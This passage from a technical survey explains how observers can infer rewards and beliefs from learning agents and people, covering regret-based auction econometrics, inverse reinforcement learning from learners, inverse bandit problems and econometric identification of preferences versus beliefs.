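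### Experiments with known values

Noam Nisan and Gali Noti could test this with data from an experiment in which they had assigned the bidders' values (*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, 2018). In the experiment, 120 people in groups of five bid for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each of the five bidders in a group had a different value per click: 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used the generalized second-price auction, and the others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which bidding one's true value is always optimal. Some people knew their value, and others had to work it out from their earnings.

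Bids never stabilized, and people changed them more often as the session went on, but regret fell. In the second half, the bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so the difference can't be due to who the low-value bidders were. They suggest that these bidders kept trying to win because they were frustrated that their sensible choice was to accept the worst positions.

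An observer who assumes low regret will mistake this overbidding for a higher value. In the second-price auctions, the least-regret estimate for the lowest-value bidders was on average 37% too high. Overall, the estimates were about as accurate as those that assume equilibrium. In the auctions where truthful bidding is optimal, the typical error was 23% of the true value for both least regret and the average bid. (Frustrated bidders in a real market can leave, so the problem may be smaller there.)

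*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) uses the regret at every possible value, not only the value with the lowest regret. It gives each value a weight proportional to exp(−w × regret), where w is a constant, and takes the weighted average. For the advertiser that started at $1, regret rises by $8 for every dollar that v falls below $1.50, but at first by only $2 for every dollar that v rises above it, so values above $1.50 get more weight than values below. If w is 1 and regret is in dollars per day, the estimate moves from $1.50 to about $1.82, closer to the true $2.50.

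A game from the paper shows the same thing with real players. One player chooses Up or Down while the other chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right, while Up pays an unknown x against Left and nothing against Right. The second player chose Left 68% of the time, and the first chose Up only 11% of the time. The equilibrium estimate of x is 13.7, the value at which Up and Down would have paid the same on average, and the whole number that gives the least regret is 13. Regret would still be only 0.33 per round if x were 10, but 2.08 if x were 17. With a w of 3, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

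Nisan and Noti tested the methods on this game and 11 others, which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run in 108 sessions of 200 rounds. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and tried to recover it. They also applied the methods to their own auctions. The table gives the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily than a simple average does.

| Method | Games, in payoff units | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in coins | Second-price auctions, in coins |
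|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3.41 | 6.46 | 9.73 or 9.87 |
| Least regret | 3.25 | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 2.29 | 4.22 | 5.09 |

The two equilibrium figures for second-price auctions come from different versions of the assumption. Quantal regret was clearly better than the other methods, and it stayed better over a wide range of w.

Some of this improvement comes from the method's starting assumptions. In the auctions, every whole number from 1 to 60 was assumed to be equally likely, and the true values were all fairly close to the middle of that range. Guessing 30.5 for everyone would have given an error of about 8.8 coins, which is lower than the error of either equilibrium method in the second-price auctions and not much higher than that of least regret. The drop from 8.8 to about 5 is a fairer measure of what the bids contributed.

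Quantal regret also stopped being more accurate than the least-regret method when the observer had more information about the payoffs. In half the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same known total, so both players' choices were evidence about the same four numbers. When Nisan and Noti used this fact, the error of the least-regret method fell from 2.90 to 1.66, while the error of quantal regret fell only from 2.33 to 1.94.

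Nisan and Noti estimated bidders' values more accurately when they dropped the first half of each second-price session, which included the early rounds when people were learning most. The least-regret error fell from 8.02 to 6.60 coins and the quantal-regret error from 5.09 to 4.46. These methods have no model of how people learn, so they treat changes in bidding mostly as mistakes. The changes may still contain information about value, but an observer would need to assume more than low regret to use it.

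The estimated value depends even on how regret is defined. Nekipelov and colleagues minimised relative regret, which is regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, point out that this favours high values, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger total. On Nisan and Noti's second-price data, minimising relative regret gave an error of 11.06 coins, compared with 8.02 for minimising absolute regret. Both estimates are in the same rationalizable set, so low regret alone gives no reason to prefer either.

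### When the alternatives reveal too little

Knowing what other bids would have earned is useful only if they would have led to different results. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow. Most had small budgets that ran out, so many bids would have cost them the same. An upper limit on v can come only from an alternative bid that would have brought more views. An agent who already gets as many views as the budget can buy has no such alternative, so a view might be worth slightly more than the agent paid for it or a hundred times more.

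The observer may also be unable to calculate what other actions would have earned. Hartline explains that if the observer knows the result of every action in every round, the rationalizable set is exact for that record. If it sees results only for the actions the learner took, it has to estimate the rest. This works if the learner tries every action often enough and the observer knows the probability of each choice. For instance, if the learner picks an action 10% of the time, the observer can count each of its results ten times to make up for the rounds in which the learner picked something else. Many learning rules don't explore enough for this, and the observer of an ordinary bandit learner doesn't see any results.

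Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it used it, for example by bidding $3 every time it had bid $2. Low swap regret is a stricter condition than low regret of the usual kind and implies it, so assuming it can narrow the set of values that fit. It doesn't help identify the reward of the agent that always plays the first arm, because that agent also has zero swap regret under every reward that ranks that arm highest or tied for highest.

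Hartline describes a proposal to use swap regret to check whether sellers' pricing algorithms are competing. A regulator may not know a seller's costs, so it finds the cost that gives the least regret and passes the seller if that regret is small enough. In a simulation by Hartline and two colleagues, the check missed some algorithms that had settled on prices above the competitive level, because those prices looked competitive for a seller with higher costs.

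A simple example reproduces the mistake. Suppose a seller sells 5 − p units at a price of p dollars. If each unit costs it $1, it earns the most by charging $3. If it charges $3.50 instead, it has some regret, but it would have none if each unit cost $2. A regulator who picks the cost with the least regret will therefore choose $2 and pass the seller, unless it has separate evidence of the seller's actual cost.

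## How much can be recovered when the learning rule is known, or nearly known?

The regulator can't infer the seller's cost because it doesn't know how the seller's algorithm turns past sales into prices. An observer who knows the learning rule can often recover the whole reward, apart from harmless differences, and may need to see only one change of policy. If the observer knows the rule only roughly, the inferred rewards may have the wrong scale.

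### Undoing one improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks only French, watching Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob hopes to work out the game's aim from how her play improves, and to become a better player than both of them.

In one model, the learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices random and improves by a rule called soft policy improvement. The learner first works out Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following its current policy π₁, counting future rewards and bonuses. Its next policy π₂ chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

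To undo this step, the observer takes logarithms. Apart from a number that depends only on the state, ln π₂(a|s)/β equals Q(s, a). This value combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows, which the observer can calculate from the two policies and subtract. What remains is

r̄(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a|s) + γ × the average of D(s′)],

where the average is over the possible next states s′. D(s′) measures how much the policy changed in s′. It is the sum over actions of π₁ ln(π₁/π₂), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ differs from the true reward only by potential shaping.

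For example, suppose a commuter can take the bus home, for a reward of 8, or walk to the park, for a reward of 0. From the park they can go home, for a reward of 10, or end the trip at a café, for a reward of 6. If γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is 8 for taking the bus, 9 for going home through the park and 5.4 for ending at the café. The commuter's β is 0.5, and at first they choose each option half the time, both at the start and in the park. After one soft improvement, they walk to the park 56% of the time and, once there, go home 88% of the time.

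From these percentages, the formula gives −1.62 for the bus, −0.39 for walking to the park, −0.25 for going home from there and −4.25 for the café. The discounted totals are −1.62 for the bus, −0.62 for walking home and −4.22 for the café. These totals correctly place walking home 1 above the bus, and the bus 2.6 above the café. The observer knows these differences while the commuter still takes the bus 44% of the time.

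The observer has to know both policies, the transition probabilities, γ and β. As with an expert, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Once the learner finishes learning, π₁ and π₂ are the same, so D is zero and the formula becomes the one for a Boltzmann expert. Knowing the rule therefore lets the observer infer the reward before the learner finishes, but leaves the same ambiguity as watching that expert.

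In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer a random policy, which scored −19.7, and the policy after one improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score. They then made the task harder by showing the observer only 1,000 actions from each policy. Some of the learners also used other rules, but the observer always assumed soft policy improvement, with a β less than half the value used in the experiment.

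| Learner's rule | Policies observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases. It did slightly worse than the Q-learner, but by less than the typical variation between runs.

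Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots that learned by yet another algorithm. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 with three of the robots. With a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99, perhaps because the robot often fell over early in training and the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. The high scores show that the recovered rewards were good enough to train on, but somewhat different rewards might have worked as well.

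### Undoing a gradient step

Many learning algorithms adjust the policy slightly along the gradient instead of recalculating all of it. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume this kind of learner and treat its reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled and effort. The gradient of the total reward is then the same weighted sum of the features' gradients, so each step gives the observer one linear equation per policy parameter. With enough independent equations, ordinary least squares recovers the weights.

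Suppose the learner has a number θ, starting at 0, for each of the three slot machines A, B and C, whose averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. It picks machines with probability proportional to exp(θ). The gradient for a machine is its probability times the difference between its average and the average over all pulls. With a learning rate of 3, the first step changes the θ values by 0.233, 0.133 and −0.367. The learner's choices have only moved from one third each to 41%, 37% and 22%, but the observer can already tell that B is 0.1 worse than A and C is 0.6 worse than A.

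If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, the same step also fits a learner with a rate of 6 and rewards half as large. The observer then knows only that the ratio between the gaps is one to six.

In the simplest version of Ramponi and colleagues' method, the observer knows the learner's policy parameters, the features' gradients and the learning rates. Their LOGEL algorithm instead estimates all three from recorded behaviour. It fits a policy to each stage of the record, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. Errors in the estimated gradients can bias the weights, and watching more steps does not remove this bias, although it made no visible difference in their experiments.

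Unlike the method in Jacq and colleagues' *Learning from a Learner*, LOGEL doesn't need every step to be an improvement, because a learner that follows the gradient may overshoot. In a grid world with five kinds of region, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of four different learners, including some that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for the gradient-following learner. LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopper. But it was given the two quantities that the hopper's reward depended on, the distance moved and the size of its actions, while the other method had to learn a neural network from scratch. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of LOGEL's success came from its better model of learning.

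Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient rule but allow the reward to be a neural network. They assume that the observer sees every state and action and knows the learning rate, which must be small. The learner changes its policy so often that there is little data from each policy, so they group consecutive episodes and treat each group as if it came from one policy. Groups that are too small make the policy estimates noisy, while groups that are too large mix different policies.

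They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with 5,000 episodes in groups of 15. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the original learner's 57.5. The first 750 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, but the estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited. The observer also had to guess the size of the learner's policy network. Guessing 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the true 16 did no harm, but guessing 32 lowered the score to 46.9.

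### How many pulls the observer needs

Guo and colleagues proved a lower bound on any observer's error in inferring a bandit's rewards from a learner's pulls, a task that *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) calls the inverse bandit problem. The bound holds for every learning rule, even if the observer knows the rule exactly.

Suppose each arm pays 1 or 0, with averages between 1/4 and 3/4, and the learner pulls some inferior arm n times on average. The observer knows the best arm's average, which removes the ambiguity of an added constant. Then there is a second bandit, identical except for the inferior arm's average, such that in at least one of the two the observer's expected error for that arm is at least

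(1/16) × 1/√n,

or 1/16 if n is less than 1.

The proof relies on the arm's average affecting the learner's behaviour only through the arm's payouts. Two coins whose chances of heads differ by much less than 1/√n give similar results over n flips. A learner that reacts to these flips will therefore behave similarly with either coin, and the observer can't reliably tell which coin the learner had. Seeing the payouts would not remove the limit, since they hardly distinguish the coins either.

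With 100 pulls, the bound is about 0.006. An observer who averaged all 100 payouts of a fair coin would typically be off by about 0.04, so the factor of 1/16 is optimistic, but the error does shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls.

This makes rewards hard to recover from a very good learner. Standard bandit algorithms pull an inferior arm a number of times proportional to ln T, where T is the number of rounds. A record of a million rounds has only twice as many of these pulls as a record of a thousand, so the lower bound falls by only about 30%.

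### Working out a gap from the last pull

Guo and colleagues found estimators that come close to this limit for two standard algorithms. One is successive elimination, the rule that the beginner at the slot machines followed. After n pulls of each remaining arm, the learner drops any arm whose average is at least 2w(n) below the leader's, where

w(n) = √(2 ln T / n).

The number w(n) is a confidence width, and chance alone very rarely moves an average further than this from the truth.

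Before the last pull of C, its average was less than 2w(n) behind the leader's, and afterwards it was at least 2w(n) behind. One pull hardly changes an average of hundreds, so the difference must have been almost exactly 2w(n). The beginner dropped C after 250 pulls in a record of 100,000 rounds, so the estimated gap is 2 × √(2 × 11.5/250), or 0.61. The beginner dropped B after about 9,000 pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.10. The true gaps are 0.6 for C and 0.1 for B.

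The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), never permanently drops an arm. It always pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus w(n), which is larger for arms with fewer pulls. When the learner switches from an inferior arm to the best one, the two arms' sums must be almost equal, so the difference between their averages is about as large as the difference between their bonuses. The observer can calculate that difference from the pull counts at the last such switch.

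For both algorithms, the expected error is at most a constant times √(ln(n√K)/n), where K is the number of arms. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the error from averaging the payouts directly. The observer is estimating the difference between the learner's own averages, and most of the remaining error comes from those averages being slightly wrong.

Guo and colleagues simulated learners choosing between two arms, with average rewards of 1 and 0.5, for 500 to 5,000 rounds. They made some learners explore more by widening the confidence intervals by different amounts. Rewards were easier to infer from learners with more regret, and doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error of the estimates at either level of exploration. With four arms, the observer's estimates were least accurate for the worst arm, because the learner pulled it least.

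They also ran UCB on battery fast-charging data, with each charging method as an arm and the battery's lifetime as the reward. The observer's estimates improved as the record got longer, even with 20 methods. One method gave a similar lifetime at low and high temperatures, but the observer estimated it more accurately at low temperatures, where the competing methods had lifetimes closer to its own and the learner took longer to reject it. In a test with genes as arms, using 400 genes instead of 100 barely changed the error for any one gene they tracked.

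In these experiments, the observer knew the learner's algorithm and its settings. This is realistic if a laboratory uses a standard algorithm to choose its experiments and someone later has only the list of experiments. It is much less realistic for people. People also often choose at random, and Guo and colleagues leave learners that do so for future work.

### Counting pulls without knowing the rule

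An observer who doesn't know the algorithm might hope to get by with the pull counts. For many good algorithms, the number of pulls of an arm with gap Δ is roughly

n = c ln T / Δ²

for some constant c, so Δ = √(c ln T / n). Suppose a learner pulls an arm 1,382 times in a million rounds. The arm's gap is 0.1 if c is 1 and 0.2 if c is 4. Under the versions of UCB and successive elimination above, c is about 2 and 8, which would make the gap about 0.14 or 0.28.

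An observer who assumes that c is 1 when it is 4 will estimate half the true gap, however many rounds they watch. Guo and colleagues therefore reject this estimator, although with c set to 8 it is the same as their own estimator for successive elimination. For successive elimination, the counts are enough to estimate the gap, but only if the observer knows c.

If the same unknown constant c applies to every arm, the observer can still recover the ratios between gaps, and so can say, for example, that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another. Guo and colleagues' estimators also recover these ratios when the observer knows the algorithm but not the constant in its confidence widths. But if c varies between arms, the ratios are wrong too.

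With explore-then-commit, the counts don't even show which of the rejected arms is worse. The earlier example had about 720 pulls each of B and C, so the formula for successive elimination would give both a gap of about 0.36, when the true gaps are 0.1 and 0.6. Someone who saw the payouts could estimate each average to within about 0.02, so the lower bound is not the obstacle. The learner used the payouts only to pick a winner, so the other information in them never affected its pulls.

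The observer might be able to tell from the order of the pulls that the learner explored at random and then committed. The observer would then know the rule, but also that the gaps can't be recovered. Knowing the rule is therefore useful only if the learner's behaviour changes when the gaps change.

### When the rule is close to a known one

Petriconi and colleagues study learners whose rule is close to a known reference rule. These learners choose arms at random, with probabilities that reflect their beliefs about each arm. Thompson sampling is the best-known rule of this kind. The learner represents its belief about each arm's average reward as a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The learner then draws a random value from each curve and pulls the arm with the highest value.

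With many arms, there is no simple formula for getting from the choice probabilities of Thompson sampling back to the beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which the probability of pulling arm a is

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ).

Here v is an increasing function from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying the inverse of v to two arms and subtracting removes κ. The learner's believed gap between a reference arm b and arm a is then

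μ_b − μₐ = σ_b v⁻¹(q_b) − σₐ v⁻¹(qₐ).

The reference arm is the one the learner pulled most over the whole record, because the observer can't be sure which arm is best.

The observer can calculate the widths because they depend on how often the learner has pulled each arm, not on what it paid. If the learner's initial beliefs about the arms are independent, then

σ² = 1/(1/σ₀² + n/s²),

where σ₀ is the initial width, n is the number of pulls and s is the standard deviation of the payouts' noise.

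Suppose σ₀ and s are both 1, and the learner has pulled machine A 24 times and machine B 8 times. The widths are then 0.20 and 0.33. If v is the cumulative normal distribution and the learner now picks A with 80% probability, v⁻¹ is 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B. The learner therefore believes A is better by 0.20 × 0.84 + 0.33 × 0.84, or about 0.45.

The observer must know the noise, the initial widths, any correlations between the initial beliefs, and v. They also need the choice probabilities in each round, which are harder to get because the record shows only one choice per round. Estimating them is easier if the learner updates its beliefs only after each batch of rounds, because the probabilities then stay fixed within a batch and can be estimated from the choice frequencies. With four arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 1,000, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that every estimated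 probability is within about 0.064 of the truth. Batches of 2,000 reduce this to 0.043, but the learner then updates half as often.

Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the learner's last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The estimates generally improved as the learner's behavior stabilized, but the researchers have no guarantee for this method because the probabilities can change over those choices.

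### Why inversion fails once the learner has settled

Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter much more when the learner nearly always picks the same arm. With the widths above, raising A's probability from 80% to 80.9% raises the believed gap by about 0.02. The same 0.9-point increase from 99% to 99.9% raises the gap by about 0.41, from 1.24 to 1.65.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner pulled an arm other than the reference arm and its probability of pulling each of those two arms met a threshold. A higher threshold makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds. Whatever the threshold, these rounds become rarer as the learner settles on one arm.

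Their main theorem allows the true rule to differ from the reference rule in two ways. Let ε be the largest difference between the two rules' choice probabilities after the same history, and δ the largest difference between their believed gaps. If ε is less than half the threshold, the observer's average error is at most

ε × (a term that shrinks as the record gets longer) + δ.

δ is zero for Thompson sampling with the same initial beliefs, because both learners update their beliefs the same way and differ only in how they use those beliefs to make choices. But the average counts excluded rounds as zero error, so part of the improvement with longer records comes from using a smaller share of the rounds.

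With two machines, the error from assuming the wrong learning rule is easy to calculate. If the learner who picks A 80% of the time is using Thompson sampling, its believed gap is 0.84 × √(0.20² + 0.33²), or 0.33, so the observer's estimate of 0.45 is more than a third too high. When beliefs about the two machines are independent, this mistake inflates the estimate by at most a factor of √2, and the absolute error shrinks as the beliefs narrow.

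Petriconi and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling and two other randomized rules for 2,000 rounds, and gave the observer the exact choice probabilities. With two and four arms, errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. They kept only runs in which the rule was close enough to the reference for the theorem to apply. In one test with eight arms, only three of the 100 Maillard sampling runs qualified. The average error with eight arms was very small, but they warn against taking this as a sign of better inversion. It was small mainly because the learner rarely gave two arms a probability of at least 40% each, the threshold they had set.

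They also gave the observer a wrong initial variance for one arm, between a quarter and four times the true value. The errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered data, as expected from the formula for σ. If the observer assumes a variance of 4 instead of 1, the calculated width is twice the true one before the first pull but only about 4% too large after eight pulls.

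A mistake about the noise would not fade in this way. After many pulls, an arm's width is close to s/√n, so an observer who assumes twice the true s will infer gaps about twice as large as those the learner believes. The observer can then recover the ratios of the gaps but not their scale, as with the unknown constant in the pull counts.

### Beliefs and rewards

Even a perfect inversion recovers only what the learner believes. The learner with 24 pulls of A and 8 of B thinks A is better by 0.45, but with this much noise, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.4 in average payout. The machines may be equally good, or B may be better. Guo and colleagues' lower bound applies to any attempt to infer the true rewards from the learner's beliefs, but not to recovering the beliefs themselves, which an observer can do exactly if they know the rule and the choice probabilities.

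The estimators for successive elimination and UCB also start from the learner's averages. They recover the true rewards because they use those averages after the learner has pulled the arm often enough to make them reliable. After 250 pulls of C, for example, the arm's average payout is typically within about 0.03 of its true value. An observer could use the beliefs recovered by Petriconi and colleagues in the same way, but beliefs are easiest to infer from choices while the learner is still unsure, when those beliefs may be far from the truth.

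Predicting the learner's next choice requires knowing its beliefs, including the wrong ones, but helping the learner requires knowing its rewards. Suppose the first documentary a film viewer watches is bad, and they conclude that they dislike documentaries. A service that recovers this belief will correctly predict that they will pick a thriller tonight. But if the service treats the belief as the viewer's taste, it will stop recommending documentaries, and the viewer may never find out that they would have enjoyed most of them.

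## Can economists separate preferences from beliefs that change with experience?

A viewer who avoids documentaries may dislike them, or may only expect to dislike them. Economists face the same ambiguity when they study how people choose jobs, schools or insurance, because a choice depends on both what someone wants and what they think will happen. They can separate preferences from beliefs under several sets of assumptions, but the best-developed method that uses only choices requires beliefs to stay constant. The methods that allow learning need data beyond choices, or an assumption about how people learn.

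The distinction matters when a policy would change people's circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for researchers to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour, so they estimated drivers' preferences and simulated the cut. They found that lowering the car tax and raising the fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such a forecast can be wrong if researchers mistake a belief for a preference.

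### A reward to match any belief

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly chooses among a few actions, considering each action's immediate reward (called "utility" in economics) and its effect on future rewards. Each action's immediate reward includes a random shock that the person sees but the observer doesn't. With the usual distribution of shocks, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form.

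Suppose a person chooses between two actions in each of three states. If their behaviour is stable, even unlimited data give the observer only three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The unknowns are six rewards, twelve probabilities describing what the person expects to happen next, and a discount factor. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices can't determine all of these, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 exactly how much remains undetermined.

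A short construction shows how bad the problem is. Let π(a|s) be the observed choice probabilities, and set β to 1. Pick any beliefs about what happens next, and any number h(s) for each state. Now let the reward be

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + h(s) − γ × (the average of h(s′) under those beliefs).

Someone with this reward and these beliefs values each state at h(s), so taking action a is worth ln π(a|s) + h(s). They therefore choose with the observed probabilities, which means that for every possible belief, some reward explains the observed choices. If h is zero everywhere, the reward is ln π(a|s), and the same reward works for all beliefs because no future state is better than another. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, in which the demonstrator wants to do exactly what it does.

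If the observer knows the beliefs, only h is undetermined, which is the ambiguity of potential shaping. Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, for example, that staying at home has a reward of zero. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the choices perfectly but mispredict what people would do after a policy change.

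### More confident, or keener on the bonus?

A two-period example shows how a change in belief can look like a difference in reward. Each year, a large group of identical workers choose between a salaried job and a sales job that sometimes pays a bonus. Apart from the bonus, the sales job is worse by 2. If workers believe the chance of a bonus is q and value it at u, the sales job is better by qu − 2. In the first year, 50% choose the sales job, so this difference is 0. In the second year, 73% do, so the difference is 1.

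| Explanation | Value of the bonus, years 1 and 2 | Believed chance of a bonus, years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers became more confident | 4, 4 | 50%, 75% |
| Workers came to value the bonus more | 4, 6 | 50%, 50% |
| Workers value the bonus highly but doubt they will get it | 8, 8 | 25%, 37.5% |

All three explanations fit exactly. Assuming that the reward stays constant excludes the second but not the third. The observer then knows only that the believed chance rose by half and that the bonus is worth at least 3, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

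The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. If 75% of sales workers get a bonus, the observer assumes that workers put their chances at 75% in both years, and so infers that the value of the bonus rose from 2.67 to 4. An observer who assumes rational expectations about people who are still learning will therefore mistake a change in their beliefs for a change in their preferences.

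An, Hu and Xiao (2018) measured this kind of error in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*. They simulated choices by people with wrong beliefs, then fitted a model that assumed their beliefs were correct. The three estimated rewards were wrong by 27%, 40% and 22%, and the errors did not shrink when the sample grew from 300 to 2,500 people.

Observers can test rational expectations if they have survey data on beliefs, but they can't make this check with data on choices alone. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a test that works even when the beliefs and the outcomes come from separate datasets that can't be matched person by person. If people's forecasts of their earnings are rational, actual earnings equal the forecasts plus unpredictable noise. Earnings should therefore have the same average as the forecasts and be at least as spread out.

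### What an approaching deadline reveals

An and colleagues replace rational expectations with the assumption that rewards and beliefs stay constant over time. Behaviour can still change, because people near the end of their working lives have fewer years left to benefit from what they do now.

Suppose women with low or high household incomes decide each year whether to work, and not working is worth 0. In the last year before retirement, they have no future to consider, so their choices depend only on the immediate reward. If 60% of low-income women and 80% of high-income women work in that year, the model implies that starting that year with a high income is worth 0.69 more than starting it with a low one.

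In the year before the final one, 64% of low-income women work, and their log odds of working are 0.17 higher than in the final year. The immediate reward is the same in both years, so the extra 0.17 must come from how they expect work to affect next year's income. If γ is 0.95, they must believe that working raises the chance of a high income by 0.17/(0.95 × 0.69), or about 26 percentage points.

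This gives only the difference between the woman's belief about her chance of a high income if she works and her belief about that chance if she doesn't. To find both, the observer must already know one of them. The estimate also assumes that not working is worth 0 at both income levels. If a high income is worth 1 more whether or not she works, the estimate drops from 26 points to 11.

A longer record removes the second problem. In An and colleagues' general method, the observer doesn't need to see the last year. The method compares changes in choices from year to year, so any constant reward cancels out. With J states, it requires 2J consecutive years of data and one known belief about what follows one action in one state. The observer can test whether choices vary enough over those years for the calculation to work, but has to get the known belief from another source. With only 2J years,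 there are just enough equations to solve for the beliefs, so the observer has almost no way to check whether rewards and beliefs stayed constant.

The method therefore allows for mistaken beliefs but assumes that people do not learn. An and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave beliefs that change to future work.

### What women expected of their incomes

An and colleagues applied their method to 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60 from a long-running household survey. They divided household income into low (up to $17,000 a year), medium (up to $150,000) and high. They assumed that high-income households in which the wife works predict their future income correctly, which gave them the one known belief. The table shows the estimated beliefs of households in which she does not work, next to what actually happened to such households.

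| Income now | | Low next year | Medium next year | High next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Believed | 39.4% | 35.5% | 25.2% |
| | Actual | 74.7% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| Medium | Believed | 24.3% | 55.6% | 20.1% |
| | Actual | 6.9% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| High | Believed | 45.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| | Actual | 0.7% | 23.7% | 75.6% |

Low-income households seem far too optimistic and high-income households far too pessimistic. An and colleagues then simulated how women would behave if they kept the same preferences but had correct beliefs. At age 55, the share working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% among low-income women and from 63.0% to 64.6% among medium-income women, but fall from 65.0% to 61.2% among high-income women.

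The estimated preferences also depend on the assumption about beliefs. Work appears most rewarding for medium-income women if the model allows beliefs to be wrong, and for high-income women if it assumes rational expectations. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be due to chance.

The estimated beliefs are hard to take literally. They imply that a household earning over $150,000 sees a 45% chance of its income falling to $17,000 or less within a year. In the fitted model, the share of women working changes by less than five percentage points between ages 55 and 60 in every income group, and the method has to attribute these small changes to beliefs about income. If women's health declines or they grow tired of work, the reward for working changes, but the model can only represent this as a belief.

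### A variable that affects only beliefs

Economists can separate preferences from changing beliefs if they find a variable that affects what people expect but not what they want. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) applies this idea to competing firms, whose decisions depend on what they think their rivals will do. The variable might change a rival's costs but have no direct effect on the firm's own profits.

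Suppose a restaurant chain decides whether to open in each of many towns, and a rival pays less to open near its own depot. The chain's profit in a town depends on whether the rival opens there, but not on where the rival's depot is.

| Town's distance from the rival's depot | Rival opens | Chain opens | Logarithm of the chain's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 62% | 0.5 |
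| Far | 20% | 69% | 0.8 |

The rival's chance of opening falls by 30 percentage points at each step. If the chain knew this, the logarithm of its odds would rise by the same amount both times, whatever competition costs it. Instead, the logarithm rises by 0.9 and then by 0.3. The observer can therefore conclude, without knowing the chain's profits, that its beliefs are wrong somewhere.

Finding out what the chain actually believes requires more information. The working-paper version of *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* shows that it is enough to know the beliefs at several values of the special variable, and in the example two are enough. But the result depends on which two beliefs are assumed to be right, and the chain's choices fit either assumption. If the chain is right about near and medium towns, competition costs it 3, and it thinks the rival has a 40% chance of opening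 in far towns. If it is right about near and far towns, competition costs it 2, and it thinks the rival has a 35% chance of opening in medium towns.

The test for correct beliefs also requires that the depot's distance not directly affect the chain's profits. If towns far from the depot are also poorer, for example, the test may reject the chain's beliefs about its rival even when they are correct. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes an application to hamburger restaurants that found biased beliefs at Burger King.

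Beliefs can change over time in this example, since an observer with enough towns could repeat the calculation every year. A suitable variable is harder to find for a single film viewer. A review might change what the viewer expects without changing how much they enjoy the film, but it can also affect their enjoyment, and an observer can't tell from the viewer's choices alone whether it did.

### Seeing what the learner saw

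Economists often have data on outcomes, such as wages, as well as on choices. *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning* (Bunting, Diegert and Maurel, 2024) uses outcomes to study people who are learning about themselves. In its model, a worker's wage depends on abilities the worker already knows about, abilities they can discover only on the job, and temporary luck. The observer sees only the wage in the job the worker chose, whereas a search engine can rerun an auction with a different bid.

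This creates a selection problem, because workers who do badly tend to leave. Suppose 200 people try sales, and half of them earn well in the first year. All 100 stay, but only 25 of the others do. In the second year, the 100 who started well earn an average of $36,000, and the other 25 earn an average of $24,000. The average among everyone still in sales is $33,600, which overstates what a typical person would earn there.

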